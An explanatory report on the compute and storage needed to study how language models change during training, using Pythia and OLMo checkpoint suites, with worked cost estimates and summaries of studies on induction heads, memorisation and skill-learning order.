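# The compute cost of studying how neural networks change during training

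## What a study of training has to pay for

Training dynamics are the changes in a neural network's parameters, internal structure and behaviour during training. The parameters are the numbers that determine the network's output. They start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them in many small steps, using a new batch of data at each step. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and can train on hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, has mostly examined finished networks. Studying training dynamics requires material that a finished network does not contain, such as copies saved earlier in training or a second network trained the same way, and someone has to compute and store it. Depending on the question, the computation required can range from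 a few ten-thousandths of the amount used to train the model to many times that amount.

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, has its own reasons to study training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a capability can appear after a small amount of further training, so tests on an unfinished model give limited assurance about the finished one. They also describe attempts to prevent a hazardous capability from forming, for example by filtering the training text, whereas later correction might only suppress it. Both testing and prevention depend on knowing when a capability forms and what causes it.

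### When does a circuit form, and does it always form?

The induction circuit is a simple example. A circuit is a group of components that together perform one computation. This one forms in transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, and is made of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One head records at each position which token came before. Another uses these records to find where the current token last appeared and what followed it. If a text contains A B and later A again, the circuit predicts B.

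A researcher who has only the finished model can find these heads, switch them off and see the prediction fail. As Barez and colleagues note, this shows that the heads are necessary in that model at that point. It leaves open when the circuit formed and whether its formation gave the model its ability to learn from context.

Finding out when the induction circuit forms requires copies of the model saved during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form*, examined about ten copies of each of three language models that use roughly one billion parameters per token. Two-thirds of the heads in the final circuit already passed Xu's test within the first 0.3 to 2% of training. But the early circuit also contained heads that later dropped out. Of all the heads in either circuit, only about a third were in both, so someone who examined only the final model would have the wrong list of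 heads for the early circuit. The available copies also limit how early a circuit can be detected. The earliest public copy of OLMoE, one of the three models, comes from 20 billion tokens into training, and Xu finds the induction circuit there already, so it could have formed much earlier.

Finding out whether the circuit always forms requires studying more than one network. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten networks at each size that differed in their random starting point. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, which relies on a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten networks at each size learned the task, though at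 widely varying times. At smaller sizes some never did, so the result from a single small network would have depended partly on luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes the same problem in comparisons across model sizes. Scores on its tasks fall into a high and a low cluster depending on the random choices, so a series with one network per size can look like a sudden breakthrough or like steady progress.

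Which version of a circuit appears can also depend on chance. A transformer with three layers and one head per layer can form three different induction circuits, and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that the starting parameters influence which one forms. It also reports that a circuit whose own parameters start out large does not always form.

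Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that an equation using the batch size and the length of text the model sees at once predicts when induction heads form, regardless of the model's size. Copies saved from a single training run can't show how these settings affect the timing, because both stay fixed throughout the run.

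### Four things to buy

A run is one training of one model from start to finish. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at one step of a run. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the initial parameters and the order or packing of the data. The data order is the exact sequence of batches the model saw. At each step, the training algorithm, or optimizer, computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. Adam, a common optimizer, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. These averages are the optimizer state, which is needed to resume a run exactly.

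A study uses the least compute when it only measures stored checkpoints. Xu's study did this, as did the Pythia part of the work by Baherwani and colleagues, since other people had already done the training runs. Such a study can only cover the runs and moments that somebody chose to save.

A branch resumes training from a checkpoint with one thing changed, and the researcher compares the result with the original run. The two runs are identical up to the fork, which makes it easier to trace a difference to the change. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some of their runs on text in which they had made most pronouns feminine, and the models scored lower on a measure of gender bias. The compute a branch needs, as a fraction of a full run, is roughly the fraction of training that remains after the fork. Branching to study the first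 few per cent of training therefore takes almost as much compute as starting again, unless the effect shows soon after the fork and the researcher can stop there.

Researchers repeat a training run with the same recipe but new random seeds to separate properties of the recipe from effects of chance in a single run. *PolyPythias* (2025), for instance, added 45 runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

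Some studies train a model again from the beginning with a different recipe, meaning changed data or settings. If some part of the data was present from the first step, this is the only way to see what the model would have become without it. Barez and colleagues regard controlled changes to the training data as the strongest evidence about its effects, but say that cost usually rules them out at realistic scale. One exception they cite is a project that trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens, with different filters for text related to biological hazards. Each recipe also needs runs with several seeds, because one run per recipe cannot separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the seed.

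Developmental interpretability explains a network's structure by tracking how it forms in stages, which mostly requires closely spaced checkpoints. For example, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) followed an induction circuit whose signal began to rise around step 2,000 and climbed rapidly from shortly before step 10,000. Studies that use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function, also need checkpoints, plus extra computation at each one to measure how tightly the error constrains the nearby parameters. Data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if particular training examples were missing or different, and checking such an estimate directly requires training runs on altered data.

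### Counting operations

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication. For a transformer with N parameters and D training tokens, training takes about 6ND operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this rule, and the chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* derives it from the matrix multiplications that make up almost all of the computation.

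When a model with N parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which computes two things at every matrix. It computes how the error depends on the matrix's parameters, so that the optimizer can update them, and how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, so that the calculation can continue into the previous layer. Each computation takes as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, and the total is about 6N.

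The rule leaves some things out. The original version of N excludes the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. This makes little difference for the largest Pythia model, which has 11.3 billion of its 12 billion parameters outside the embeddings, but the smallest has only 19 million of a nominal 70 million outside them. The rule also ignores the work of comparing tokens inside the attention heads. By the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that work would add about 3% for the largest Pythia model and about a third for the smallest, at Pythia's text length of 2,048 tokens. Models known as mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these N means the active part. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the rule in this form, and describes it as appropriate for its models because they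 use all their parameters on every token.

Suppose a researcher wants to score one million tokens of text at each of 154 checkpoints, the number that Pythia provides per model, and that the original run took in 300 billion tokens. Scoring needs only forward passes:

(2 × N × 1 million × 154) ÷ (6 × N × 300 billion) ≈ 0.00017

That is about 0.02% of the compute used for the run. N cancels, so the share is the same for small and large models. A million tokens is realistic, since Xu's test text had 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, or 512,000 tokens per checkpoint. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the compute requirements compare as follows.

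| Purchase | Operations | Share of the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 million tokens at 154 checkpoints | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Branch over the last 21% of training | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 21% |
| One more run with a new seed | 2.2 × 10²² | 100% |
| Five data mixtures with three seeds each | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1,500% |

Some methods need more compute than this. A method that needs gradients uses 6N operations per token instead of 2N. A method that tests every component separately needs at least one forward pass per component, and the 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 384 attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues did test heads one by one, but on a single short prompt. They also checked that a network did not lose the task once it had learned it, which let them find when it was learned by binary search, using about eight checkpoints instead of 154. If a method needs only forward passes, a researcher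 would have to score nearly six billion tokens at each of 154 checkpoints to use as much compute as the training run.

### Storage

A checkpoint in a 16-bit format takes 2 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint of a 12-billion-parameter model therefore takes 24 GB, and 154 of them take 3.7 TB. Just downloading them at one gigabit per second would take more than eight hours.

Optimizer states take up much more space than the parameters. EleutherAI, which led the Pythia project, counts 12 bytes per parameter for Adam in its guide to transformer arithmetic: 4 for a more precise copy of the parameters and 4 for each of the two running averages. That adds 144 GB to each checkpoint of the same model, bringing the full set to about 26 TB, seven times as much. A team that saves only the parameters can still measure everything it needs to, but anyone who later wants to branch from a checkpoint has to restart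 the averages from zero, and that alone will make the first steps of the branch differ from the original run. Checkpoints of mixture-of-experts models have to hold all the parameters, not just the active ones. OLMoE uses about one billion parameters per token but stores about seven billion.

### Hours on different chips

Research papers often report compute in GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran. These figures can be added or compared directly only when the chips are the same. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, NVIDIA lists a peak of 312 trillion operations per second for its A100 and 1,979 trillion for the later H100. The H100 figure is for sparsity, a mode that skips zeros in a fixed pattern and that ordinary training does not use. A footnote in the datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024) gives the speed without sparsity as half that, or about 990 trillion,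 a little over three times the A100's. Google's TPUs vary even more. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* lists 140 trillion for the TPU v3 and 920 trillion for the v6e. Older TPUs also have two cores that users treat as separate accelerators, so an hour on a "TPU" may mean an hour on half a chip.

No training run reaches its processors' peak speed. Google compared large training runs and found that they used between 21% of peak (GPT-3 on V100 processors) and 56% (Google's own tests on the TPU v4). EleutherAI's rule of thumb for the A100 is 120 trillion operations per second, or 38% of peak. At that speed, the 12-billion-parameter run in the table would take 50,000 A100-hours, and scoring its checkpoints would take under nine A100-hours. The same run would take about 16,000 H100-hours at 38% of peak, or about 134,000 TPU v3 chip-hours at 32%, the figure Google lists for one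 large model on that chip. Speed also depends on the number format. Xu had to evaluate the earliest Pythia checkpoints in slower 32-bit arithmetic because attention values in a nearly random network are too small for the 16-bit format.

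## Pythia: one controlled suite that others could reuse

Many studies that only read stored checkpoints use Pythia, a checkpoint suite that the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023. A checkpoint suite is a public set of models with many checkpoints each, usually with the training data and code.

Language models with public checkpoints existed before Pythia, but they were hard to compare. Biderman and colleagues found that the model with the fewest checkpoints had 30 in the GPT-Neo family, eight in BLOOM and two in OPT. The GPT-Neo models differed in their training data and its order, and OPT's training data was private. The team wanted models that differed in size and as little else as possible, and they wanted researchers to be able to match every checkpoint to the exact text the model had been trained on by then.

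### Design and checkpoint schedule

Pythia consists of 16 models in eight sizes: 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. The Pile is a collection of mostly English text from 22 sources, such as academic papers, web pages, books and program code.

Every model trained for 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That is 2,097,152 tokens per step and just under 300 billion per model. The standard Pile contains 334 billion tokens, so models trained on it stopped before completing one pass. The deduplicated Pile contains 207 billion, so models trained on it began a second pass near step 98,700. Within each version of the data, all eight models trained on the same batches in the same order, and a public script can rebuild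 any batch.

The team put comparability above performance, so they trained every Pythia model with the same batch size, even though small models usually use smaller batches than large ones. For models under a billion parameters, this batch size is four to eight times the usual one. Training was still stable, and the Pythia models scored about as well on standard tests as OPT models of the same size. The larger batches also allowed training to use more GPUs at once. The 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 GPUs, but could have used only four with the batch size from the GPT-3 series.

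Each model has 154 checkpoints. The first is the untrained network at step 0, the next ten are at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 come every 1,000 steps until the end of training. The 16 models together have 2,464 checkpoints, which take up about 15 TB at two bytes per parameter.

### What the training cost

An appendix to the Pythia paper lists the GPU-hours for one model of each size, all on 40 GB A100s. The last column below is the GPU-hours divided by the number of GPUs.

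| Model | GPUs | A100-hours | Duration in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 32 | 510 | 16 |
| 160M | 32 | 1,030 | 32 |
| 410M | 32 | 2,540 | 79 |
| 1B | 64 | 4,830 | 75 |
| 1.4B | 64 | 7,120 | 111 |
| 2.8B | 64 | 14,240 | 223 |
| 6.9B | 128 | 33,500 | 262 |
| 12B | 256 | 72,300 | 282 |
| One of each | | 136,070 | |

More than half of the hours went into the largest model. The five smallest together account for 12%, which helps explain why later projects that needed new runs mostly used small models.

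The 6ND rule puts the 12-billion-parameter model at 50,000 A100-hours, but training took 72,300. Much of the gap probably comes from a memory-saving option in the training configuration, which makes the GPUs discard most intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. This raises the work per token from about 6N to about 8N operations, which alone would bring the estimate to 67,000 hours.

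The whole project used about four times the total in the table, because the team trained models on two versions of the Pile and trained both sets twice. In the preliminary suite, three of the sizes had batches of 4 million tokens, the learning rate of the two largest models fell to zero instead of to a tenth of its peak, and no model had a checkpoint before step 1,000, so the team retrained everything. The appendix gives a total of 544,280 A100-hours, which is exactly four times the table's 136,070. The true figure was probably higher, because this total counts both rounds at the same number of hours even though the first was slower. The second round used FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention that, according to the appendix, gave a large gain in speed.

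Retraining made no difference to benchmark scores, so half of the compute was wasted for anyone who only wanted finished models. But it gave researchers studying training a cleaner comparison between sizes and eleven early checkpoints per model, and much of the later work on Pythia depends on those.

### Memorisation and the order of the data

In one of its own studies, the team tested whether a model memorises text better if it sees the text late in training. Several authors had expected it to, because the model has less time to absorb late text into more general knowledge. If they were right, a developer could protect sensitive text by placing it early in training.

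The team counted a sequence as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They tested every training sequence in the order of training and counted the memorised sequences in each block of 512. If memorised sequences appear at a constant rate and independently of each other, these counts follow a Poisson distribution. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted that distribution very closely, with and without deduplication. Position in the training order therefore has little effect on memorisation, and moving a sensitive text to the beginning or end will not prevent it. The team still suggested placing such text early, so that a developer can notice the problem before the run is over. The comparison pools blocks from the whole run, so it could miss a slow drift in the rate.

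Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, offer a possible explanation for the weak effect of order. They took 128 sequences, half of them memorised, for each of six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At a series of checkpoints they simulated one training step on a batch that included the sequence. They then split the resulting change in the model's error on that sequence into contributions from the sequence itself, the other training data and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters). For memorised sequences that occur more than five times in the data, the other data kept pushing the error back up, and repetition restored the memory. For those that occur five times or fewer, the other data had almost no effect on average. Order would then matter little, because a rare text memorised early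 survives to the end of training and a frequent one is refreshed throughout.

The same study shows that memorisation begins early. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the error on memorised sequences had separated from the error on comparable unmemorised ones by step 256 for frequent sequences and by step 1,000 for rare ones, less than 1% of the way through training. Working from the step 10,000 checkpoint alone, a simple classifier predicted with 90.6% accuracy which of the 128 sequences the finished model would memorise, compared with 84.4% for a classifier that used only the error.

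Eichin and colleagues took their memorised sequences from a list that the Pythia team published in 2023, but could not reproduce the memorisation for 10 to 20% of them. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, so they suspect rounding differences across different hardware and software. A strict 32-token match fails if even one token differs. They also had no optimizer states, so they left Adam's running average of gradients out of the simulated steps and estimated the average of squared gradients from samples of the data.

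These studies all use stored checkpoints, but measuring memorisation still takes a lot of compute. The test covers 64 of every 2,048 training tokens, or 1/32, and needs only forward passes, which take a third of the operations of training. One scan of one checkpoint therefore uses about 1/96 of the compute of the original run, and scanning all 154 checkpoints would use 1.6 times as much compute as training the model. Biderman and colleagues say that testing every reasonable combination of prompt length and continuation length would take about as much compute as retraining the whole suite. By this count, that is roughly a hundred combinations of similar length. A companion study, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), used only seven checkpoints for most of its experiments because of the compute required.

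A study that needs only the overall memorisation rate can reduce compute by testing a sample of sequences. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) found in a pilot that 1,000 sequences were enough to reproduce the threefold rise in memorisation from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, which was already known from much larger sets. The study covered all eight sizes at six checkpoints with one or two A100 GPUs.

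### Term frequency and accuracy

The Pythia team also studied when a model's accuracy on a question starts to depend on how often the relevant terms occur in its training data. Earlier work had found this link in finished models. With Pythia, the team could count how often the terms had occurred up to each checkpoint.

The Pythia paper tested arithmetic by asking the models trained on deduplicated data to add or multiply a number from 0 to 99 and a number from 1 to 50. It compared accuracy for each first number with how often that number had appeared in the training data so far. To test factual knowledge, it used trivia questions from TriviaQA and counted the training sequences that mention all the important names in a question and its answer. The paper reports a marked change after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training. From then on, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more were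 more accurate on questions whose terms appeared more often in the data, while most smaller models showed little of this pattern.

The detailed results for multiplication suggest a more gradual change. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most and least frequent tenths of the first numbers when the prompt included four solved examples.

| Step | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
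|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The two larger models already had a gap of about 30 points at step 39,000. Without solved examples in the prompt, the gap in the 2.8-billion-parameter model stayed below 11 points and ended at 4.0, lower than the 8.8 at step 13,000. The gap widened sharply between steps 91,000 and 117,000, but the second pass through the deduplicated data began in the same interval, and the study does not separate the effect of repetition from that of further training. The correlation also does not establish that frequency causes the accuracy, because round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply.

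This study needed very little compute. Its 5,000 multiplication questions come to roughly a million tokens, even with 16 solved examples before each one. Scoring them at six checkpoints takes less than 0.001% of the operations used in the training run. The six checkpoints are 26,000 steps apart, with 25 other saved checkpoints between each consecutive pair, so anyone could find out more precisely when the change happened with almost no extra compute.

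### Events that fall between checkpoints

Other changes happen too fast to follow in the saved checkpoints. The induction circuit is the best-known case. Barez and colleagues found that it formed in an earlier set of models at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, a window that contains only one Pythia checkpoint, step 2,000. In Pythia itself, much of the change comes sooner. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracked 22 checkpoints in two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, and scored how strongly their attention heads attend to the previous token. In both models the score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, about a billion tokens later. A characteristic pattern in the attention-head weights appeared in the same interval, so the study could not determine whether the pattern or the behaviour came first.

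Sometimes the gap between checkpoints comes from which ones the researcher chose to study. Xu found that in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the induction circuit and a growing tendency to attend to the first token of a text appeared at the same checkpoint, step 3,000, but the previous checkpoint Xu studied was step 512. Checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are available for download and might show that one appeared before the other.

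When the public checkpoints miss the period researchers want to study, they have to train a model again. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how the influence of training examples on one another changes while the induction circuit forms. They found the public checkpoints too sparse between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, so they trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. In these checkpoints, the heads' induction score started to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens did. Their run used a different data order and different hardware, so it shows how such a model develops, but the timing in the original run could differ. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes training several small GPT-2 models from scratch for the same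 reason, with 30 checkpoints in the first 10 billion tokens, compared with Pythia's 14 after step 0. Each run took about 70 hours on one A6000, a workstation GPU.

The compute needed to fill a gap depends on where the gap falls. According to the GPU-hour table, the first 1,000 steps took about 18 A100-hours for the 410-million-parameter model and about 500 for the largest. Repeating the largest model's first 20,000 steps, the stretch Lee and colleagues covered with their tiny model, would take about 10,000 A100-hours. The starting parameters and data order are public, and Adam's running averages start at zero, so a rerun can begin exactly where the original did, though rounding differences will slowly make the two runs diverge. To repeat a stretch late in training, a researcher would need the optimizer state from the start of that stretch.

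The spacing also limits studies of individual updates. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the difference between neighbouring checkpoints as a stand-in for the training updates, but from step 1,000 on, each difference is the sum of 1,000 updates. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates how much a model memorises from training on a given sequence. It has to treat the roughly one million sequences between two checkpoints as if the model had seen them all at the same time.

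The checkpoint schedule is more than dense enough for studying slower changes. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) needed only eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models to show which of two kinds of attention head appears first. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, and function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples, appeared around step 16,000.

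### Use in 2026

More than three years after its release, Pythia is still a standard choice for this kind of work. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) call it the most prominent suite with intermediate checkpoints in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*. They tested whether recent parameter changes predict the next ones, using 123 points in the training of each of three Pythia models. Small groups of parameters, such as biases, changed more predictably than the large weight matrices. In October, *Mode Dynamics* (2026) used 51 checkpoints of the smallest model to test a theory of learning. Two papers from November use checkpoints spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026)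 uses 29 at each of five sizes, with two seeds per size from the later PolyPythias release.

Pythia's early checkpoints are a large part of its appeal. Aoyama and colleagues judged it the only available model family with checkpoints early enough to show induction heads forming, since the first checkpoint of the OLMo models they considered comes after 4 billion tokens of training. Convenience probably matters too. The download page for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* showed 526,447 downloads in one month in mid-2026, although automated software tests may account for many of them.

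### What one recipe cannot show

Pythia has one seed per size, so a difference between two sizes could be due to chance. The team considered adding more seeds but decided against it, estimating that 25 would cost about $10 million. Each set of eight models takes 136,070 A100-hours, so the estimate assumes roughly $3 per A100-hour.

The shared data order removes one source of difference between sizes, but it also means that if all eight models change at the same step, the cause could be the text they all saw just before it. Agreement between two Pythia sizes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent runs. The near-identical timing in the two models studied in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* is an example of this weaker evidence.

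All the models also follow the same learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, and it falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak by step 143,000. A checkpoint from the middle of the run was saved while the learning rate was still high, so it differs from a model trained on a schedule that ends at that step. The peak is lower for larger models, from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.00012 for the largest, so comparing models of different sizes also means comparing different learning rates.

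Xu used 32-bit arithmetic only for the earliest checkpoints. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used it for every Pythia checkpoint it studied, because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in training. Using 32 bits instead of 16 doubles the memory a checkpoint takes up.

Pythia's age is the hardest limit to work around. The Pile dates from 2020, and 300 billion tokens is little by current standards. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open model family, includes four models trained on 22 trillion tokens, more than 70 times as many. The largest Pythia model scores 32% on the harder part of ARC, a school science test, and 22% on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test. Guessing would score about 25% on either. The model has had no training to follow instructions and no reinforcement learning.

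This matters for the questions alignment researchers most want to answer. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI should be able to predict a model's properties from early signs in training. The challenge, they say, is to extend these predictions from overall error to capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behaviour. Pythia's checkpoints can show how a model learns to copy, memorise or recall facts. But they can't show how a behaviour develops if it appears only in more capable models or only after instruction training.

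## OLMo: checkpoints from larger models with several training stages

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, publishes language models called OLMo together with their training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. The largest OLMo model has 32 billion parameters, compared with 12 billion for the largest Pythia model, and the newest generation trained on almost 20 times as much text as Pythia. OLMo models also go through later training stages that Pythia models lack.

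Pretraining on a broad mix of mainly web text still takes up most of the compute. It is followed by mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data with more mathematics and higher-quality documents. Olmo 3 adds a long-context stage, which uses long documents so that the model can work with up to 65,000 tokens at once. These stages produce a base model, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or to reason step by step before it answers.

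### Three generations of checkpoints

The first report, *OLMo* (2024), estimates that pretraining its 7-billion-parameter models used 239 megawatt-hours of energy. OLMo 2 has models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and the three larger ones trained on 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion tokens, respectively. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the release includes thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Each of the three larger models is an average of several mid-training runs on differently ordered data, so none of them is the last checkpoint of any single run.

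Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that Ai2 released all the intermediate checkpoints, as well as some from reinforcement learning. The smaller model took 1,413,814 steps of pretraining, about 47,600 of mid-training and 11,921 of long-context training. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, list the checkpoints they used from each stage. Nearly all fall on multiples of 1,000 steps, including consecutive multiples such as 1,411,000 and 1,412,000. If Ai2 kept that spacing throughout, the smaller model alone has nearly 1,500 checkpoints, which would take up about 21 TB at two bytes per parameter, compared with 15 TB for the whole Pythia suite.

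A thousand steps cover 4.2 billion tokens in pretraining and 2.1 billion in mid-training, where the batches are smaller. Checkpoints at this spacing are close enough to follow gradual changes, but there are none between the untrained network and step 1,000. Pythia has eleven checkpoints in that range, and its induction circuits form during those steps.

The gap affected a study by Shirin Abkenar and colleagues of when models start to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia the preference begins to grow before 100 million tokens, but in Olmo 3 they could not see it begin. The tests used about 30 short prompts and took a couple of hours on one or two H100s.

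They also measured how similar each checkpoint's internal representation of a word is to the final one, as a sign of when its meaning settles. The similarity levelled off after 100 billion tokens in Pythia and about 2 trillion in Olmo 3, both roughly a third of the way through the run. This suggests the measure depends on the run's length as well as on learning, because representations keep changing while the learning rate is high. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn word forms before meanings, but some of the delay they found between the two could come from this measure.

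The OLMo models also give a less controlled comparison of model sizes than Pythia does. The two Olmo 3 models differ in batch size (about 4 and 8 million tokens) and in peak learning rate (0.0003 and 0.0006). Ai2 originally planned the smaller model's learning-rate schedule for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched its second half to reach 5.93 trillion. It cut the larger model's schedule off at 5.5 trillion. Any of these, rather than size, could explain a difference between the two models.

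Ai2 publishes the actual tokens that the Olmo 3 base models trained on, along with the training code, which should be enough to rebuild the data order. An exact restart also needs the optimizer state, but most people download models in the Hugging Face format, which holds only the parameters. Ai2's training software can convert between this format and its own, but it cannot restore the missing optimizer state, so an exact restart needs the original training checkpoint. With Adam's states included, 1,500 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model would take up almost 150 TB.

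### What Olmo 3 cost to train

Training Olmo 3 Think 32B, the larger reasoning model, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the finished model. About 47 days went into the base model and 9 into post-training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour. That figure covers the whole cluster for all 56 days, although pretraining used only half of it for the first 9.5 days. The GPU-hours below are calculated from the reported days and the number of GPUs.

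| Stage | Days | GPUs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 5.5 trillion tokens | 9.5, then 35 | 512, then 1,024 | 977,000 |
| Mid-training, two runs of 100 billion tokens | 1.5 | 1,024 | 37,000 |
| Long-context stage, 100 billion tokens | 1 | 1,024 | 25,000 |
| Post-training | 9 | up to 1,024 | up to 221,000 |

At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, pretraining would have taken about 780,000 H100-hours. Crashes, restarts and other engineering problems account for the rest. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) separately gives an even higher figure for the same run, about 1.05 million H100-hours. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took almost 50 times as many operations as it did for the largest Pythia model.

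The post-training days include a good deal of searching for good training settings. For the first stage, Ai2 tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least a day spent dealing with stability problems. After the release, Ai2 continued the best of these runs for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, or 113,000 H100-hours, to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

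The smaller base model, including a first stage of fine-tuning, took 246,513 H100-hours, or about $490,000 at the same price. Its later stages are much cheaper to repeat. At the reported 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, 100 billion tokens of mid-training take about 3,600 H100-hours, or $7,200. A researcher studying how mid-training changes this model could therefore repeat that stage for less than 2% of the cost of pretraining.

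### Do models learn skills in the same order?

Several groups have released checkpoints, so researchers can test whether a pattern in one model's training also appears in models from other teams. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for the order in which models learn skills. The paper's "implicit curriculum" hypothesis is that different models learn skills in a similar order, that they learn a combined skill no earlier than its components, and that skills with similar internal representations develop along similar curves.

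The study uses 91 tasks, of which 53 are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital or translating a word. The other 38 chain simple operations, for example by turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models come from four families: OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion), Pythia (410 million to 12 billion) and LLM360, a project that publishes models with their checkpoints (Amber and Crystal, 7 billion each). Amber was trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on more code. Liu and colleagues scored about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the full 300 billion for Pythia.

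A task counts as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answers more than 80% of the questions exactly right. This gives the order in which each model learned the tasks. Liu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each pair of models' orders, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Over 45 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying and simple cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to first, then changes of letter case, word forms and translation. Many of the combined tasks came last.

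The agreement extends across model families. Amber correlates with the three OLMo 2 models at 0.82 to 0.88. Different teams trained Amber and OLMo 2 on different data, so a shared data order cannot explain this agreement, although it could explain agreement between two Pythia models. The study has only one training run of each model, so it cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement is due to chance.

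The result depends heavily on the definition of learning. If a task counts as learned once the model reaches half of its own best score, the average correlation falls to 0.53, and for one pair it is below 0.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach half of a low best score without being able to do the task. That is plausible, but a fixed threshold also ranks tasks by difficulty. Models may agree on which tasks are hard without agreeing as closely on when each task starts to improve. Tasks that a model never learns tie for last place in its order, which increases the agreement between models that fail at the same tasks. Scores on some combined tasks that involve reversing a word stayed near zero throughout training.

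The evidence that components come first is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than either component. In 19 cases it learned the combined task before one of the components, and in three it learned it before both. Ties count in favour of the hypothesis, and they are likely because the checkpoints are far apart. Twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion tokens apart, whereas Olmo 3 probably has more than 200 checkpoints in that range.

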